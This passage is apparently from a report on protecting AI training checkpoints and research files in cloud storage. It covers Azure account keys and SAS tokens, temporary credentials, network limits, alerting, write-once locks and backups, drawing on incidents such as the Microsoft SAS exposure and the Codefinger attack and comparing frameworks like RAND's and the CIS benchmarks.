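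Using a storage account for public files depends on people putting nothing else in it, because anything saved there by mistake is public immediately. The owner also pays for downloads. Google Cloud warns that a stranger can run up a large bill by repeatedly downloading big files, and suggests a setting called Requester Pays, which charges the downloader instead. Downloaders then need a billing account, which is inconvenient for a public release. A lab can avoid both the bill and the storage account by publishing on a site such as Hugging Face.

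### Turning off account keys in Azure

Forbidding account-key access removes the cause of the Microsoft exposure more directly than any other setting. Azure then rejects every request that relies on an account key, including requests that use an account or service SAS, but still accepts user delegation SAS tokens.

Microsoft's own publications disagree about whether customers have to do this themselves. In September 2025, Azed and colleagues wrote that account-key access is disabled by default. The current documentation contradicts them for accounts created in the web portal and for those created by a program:

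- Microsoft's *Create an Azure storage account* marks key access as enabled by default in the portal.
- For accounts created from a template, Microsoft lists the default value as null, "which is equivalent to true".
- The reference for creating accounts through web requests, also from Microsoft, gives the same default.

The portal guide is partly out of date, since it still lists anonymous access as allowed by default. But all three documents and the page dedicated to the setting agree about account keys, so key access is on unless the owner, or a policy set by the owner's organization, turns it off. Azed and colleagues may have been thinking of the change to anonymous access.

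The mistake affects their advice to investigators. Because Azure doesn't log the creation of SAS tokens, they suggest looking for a configuration change that turns on account-key access. But an account with the default settings has had key access on from the start, so there is no such change to find. An investigator who took its absence as a sign that no tokens were created could miss years of them.

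Turning the setting off can break existing work. Azure services that use account keys to reach storage lose access. For example, Azure Cloud Shell, a command line in the browser, can no longer open the users' files it keeps in a storage account. Microsoft advises owners to check their metrics and logs first for programs that still use keys or SAS tokens, then move those programs to Entra ID. The logs are off by default, so a team has to turn them on and wait long enough to catch jobs that run only occasionally.

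Anyone with permission to manage the storage account can turn key access back on, and the built-in roles with that permission can also fetch the keys. An organization can prevent this with Azure Policy, a service that enforces rules across many accounts. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* describes a fictional company that applies such a rule to all the storage accounts behind its AI document processing. The rule can start in "Audit" mode, which only reports accounts that allow keys, and move to "Deny" once the company has fixed its programs. In "Deny" mode, the rule would stop a researcher in a hurry from turning key access back on, but an intruder with the rights Storm-0501 obtained could probably remove the policy first.

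This control seems practical even for very large training runs, since OpenAI's appear to work without account keys.

### Expiry limits and short-lived credentials

A team that still needs account SAS tokens can limit how long they last with an expiry policy in "Block" mode. With a seven-day limit, the link on GitHub would have stopped working within a week instead of after nearly three years. Microsoft probably didn't have this option, because Wiz reported in 2023 that Azure set no upper limit on token lifetimes.

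The limit would also have frustrated the researchers, because someone would have had to replace the link about 150 times to keep the download working for the 1,069 days it was public. People tend to look for ways around a rule like that, so a short expiry suits a link shared with one partner much better than a public download.

In Codefinger's case the equivalent problem was the permanent AWS key. AWS calls the theft of such keys the root cause of these attacks and a large share of other security incidents, and says the most effective protection is never to create them. It offers temporary credentials instead:

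- Programs on AWS machines can take on a role, which supplies temporary credentials.
- Programs outside AWS can get them through a service called IAM Roles Anywhere.
- Staff can get them by signing in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

Training runs last far longer than any of these credentials. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run would have needed about 216 sets of credentials if each had lasted six hours. The AWS software libraries fetch new credentials before the old ones expire, so the job can continue. Expiry causes problems only if someone has pasted a temporary credential into the job's settings by hand.

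An Azure managed identity belongs to a machine or service, so the program doesn't store a key. Microsoft's *Configure access control for storage accounts* ranks managed identities first for programs running in Azure, followed by other program identities in Entra ID, then the user delegation SAS, with account keys as a last resort.

Outside collaborators are harder to accommodate. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data from Cloud Storage* (2019) recommends giving them temporary tokens instead of permanent credentials, and on Azure a user delegation SAS does this. But it lasts at most seven days and the collaborator can't renew it, so for a month-long experiment the lab has to send new links every week or set up an identity for the collaborator. An identity takes more work at the start, but the lab can remove it later without affecting anyone else.

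A stolen temporary credential still works for a few hours, long enough to copy a large model's weights. An intruder who controls the training machine can also keep requesting new credentials. Temporary credentials mainly protect against old leaks. Most of the 2022 secrets that GitGuardian retested still worked years later, whereas temporary AWS credentials from that time would all have expired.

### Limiting access by network

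A leaked credential is much less useful if the storage service also checks where a request comes from. MITRE ATT&CK suggests accepting requests only from expected internet addresses, as well as checking the user's identity. Google Cloud recommends VPC Service Controls, which draw a boundary around a customer's cloud services and can block data from leaving even when someone has stolen a valid credential. A new Azure storage account has a public internet address by default, which the owner can replace with private connections.

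Such limits would probably have stopped Codefinger. S3 did the copying internally, but the attackers still had to send it instructions, and S3 would have refused these unless the attackers had also broken into a machine on the victim's network.

IP address rules are weaker against a thief who copies files within the cloud. A boundary around services works better here because it can block copies to an outsider's bucket, and Google recommends one against malicious transfer jobs for that reason. Azure's "Permitted scope for copy operations" setting would not keep checkpoints in. As Microsoft's portal guide describes it, the setting controls which accounts may send data to the account being configured, and a thief's own account would have no such restriction.

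Network limits are awkward for research because collaborators work from universities, homes and other clouds. A lab could keep its training checkpoints behind strict network limits and copy only the files a partner needs to a separate account with looser rules, so that the partner never has a route to the rest.

Administrators also need to check whether other services give access to the bucket. Google Cloud warns that a misconfigured load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers, can expose files in a private bucket.

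### Logging with alerts

Object logging on the checkpoint buckets would not have blocked either attack. It helps during an attack only if a person or an automated system responds to the log entries.

Training systems make this easier than most storage, because few identities should ever touch a checkpoint. A lab could set alerts for:

- a read by any identity other than the training and evaluation jobs
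- a first write using SSE-C
- a new deletion rule, or a change to logging, versioning or encryption settings
- a request to list containers using a SAS token

ATT&CK's suggested warning sign for theft is a jump in reads by a new user or role, followed by data going to outside addresses. At a lab, a new evaluation project could also cause a jump in reads, so the outside transfer is the stronger sign of theft.

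An alert at 3 a.m. may not help if nobody acts on it until morning. AWS describes connecting alerts to programs that respond automatically. A lab could have such a program disable a credential the first time someone uses it to write with SSE-C, but a false alarm might stop a training run. An automatic response is safest for actions the lab never takes legitimately.

Intruders may also target the logs. ATT&CK notes that they can set a deletion rule on the bucket that holds the logs, and Google Cloud warns that they can redirect or disable the delivery of new entries. Both AWS and Google Cloud support collecting logs in a central account or project. Write-once retention on that central log storage would protect entries already delivered, even if the intruder took over the training account.

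### Versions, locks and separate copies

Google Cloud points out that versioning doesn't help if someone deletes the whole bucket, and recommends adding soft delete, which keeps deleted data for a set period. Microsoft recommends setting soft delete on Azure to at least seven days, but a week is short for an archive of finished models that nobody opens for months.

Write-once retention goes further by letting the owner set a period during which nobody can change or delete a file. Amazon calls the feature Object Lock, Google offers it for whole buckets and for single objects, and Azure calls it an immutability policy. An intruder could still upload an encrypted copy under the same name to a locked S3 bucket, but the original would survive as an earlier version that a deletion rule could not remove.

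All three clouds let the owner set the lock so that even an administrator can't shorten the lock period, but they also offer weaker modes that someone with enough rights can undo. Storm-0501 removed many of its victim's protections before deleting data, which shows the risk of relying on the weaker modes.

Mistakes in the strict mode can be expensive. A training job that deletes old checkpoints to make room would fail to free any space, and the lab would pay to store every checkpoint until its lock expired. An intruder could also set a very long retention period to run up the victim's bill, which Google Cloud lists as a form of attack. Locking a week of full checkpoints from the example run for ten years would cost nearly $10 million at S3's list price.

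Locking one copy a day in a separate account avoids most of this, because the training job can still delete its own files. Copying 14 TB a day uses an average of 1.3 gigabits per second, a small load for a cluster that handles checkpoints this large.

For a backup, the choice of account matters more than the choice of region, because the same administrator's key gives access to a copy in the same account even if it is stored on another continent. It is also safer for the backup account to fetch the files than for the training account to send them, because the training system then needs no permission to write to the backup.

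The lab should also practise restoring checkpoints from backups. MITRE ATT&CK recommends testing backups regularly. For a checkpoint, a useful test would load the file, compare its hash with the original's and run a few training steps.

A backup copy can also be stolen, so the backup account needs the same read logging and network limits as the original account. Fewer people probably need access to it, since nobody uses it for daily work.

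### What frameworks and benchmarks require

Rules written for AI developers mostly set goals and leave the storage settings to the company. In 2024, the research institute RAND published an influential early framework that defined five levels of security for model weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. It recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. A lab following that advice would have good reason to log reads and turn off account keys, but would have to work out those settings itself.

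Under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should keep a register of where they store unreleased weights, encrypt them in storage, and review at least every six months who and what can access them. Such a review could easily miss a leaked account SAS, because Azure keeps no list of these tokens. The reviewer would have to check whether the account accepts keys at all.

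California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, but it doesn't prescribe a method. This requirement is also about weights, whereas the private files in the Microsoft case included passwords and workstation backups.

General guidance on cloud security is more specific about settings. To protect cloud data, the US agencies NSA and CISA (2024) recommended strict permissions and tools that look for exposed data. They linked this advice to ATT&CK's technique for reading stored objects. In *WKLD.07*, AWS tells customers to log data events for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data, which would include a checkpoint bucket at almost any lab.

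The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes the most direct requirements in its benchmarks, which list recommended settings for each major cloud. Level 1 items are meant for nearly everyone, while Level 2 items are for organizations that need more security and can accept more cost or inconvenience.

Disabling storage account key access would have stopped the link that exposed Microsoft's research data from working. Tenable's *Ensure 'Allow storage account key access' for Azure Storage Accounts is 'Disabled'* reproduces this control from version 4.0.0 of the Azure benchmark, where it is a Level 1 item. Version 5.0.0 keeps it, according to Powerpipe, a tool that checks cloud settings.

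Logging has a lower priority. Tenable's *Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service* gives the version 3.0.0 item on logging every read, write and deletion. The item is Level 2 and comes with a warning against turning on logging before establishing a need for it. An organization could therefore meet every Level 1 item in that version and still have no record of who read its checkpoints. The item's sample command keeps logs for 90 days, far less time than the Microsoft link was public.
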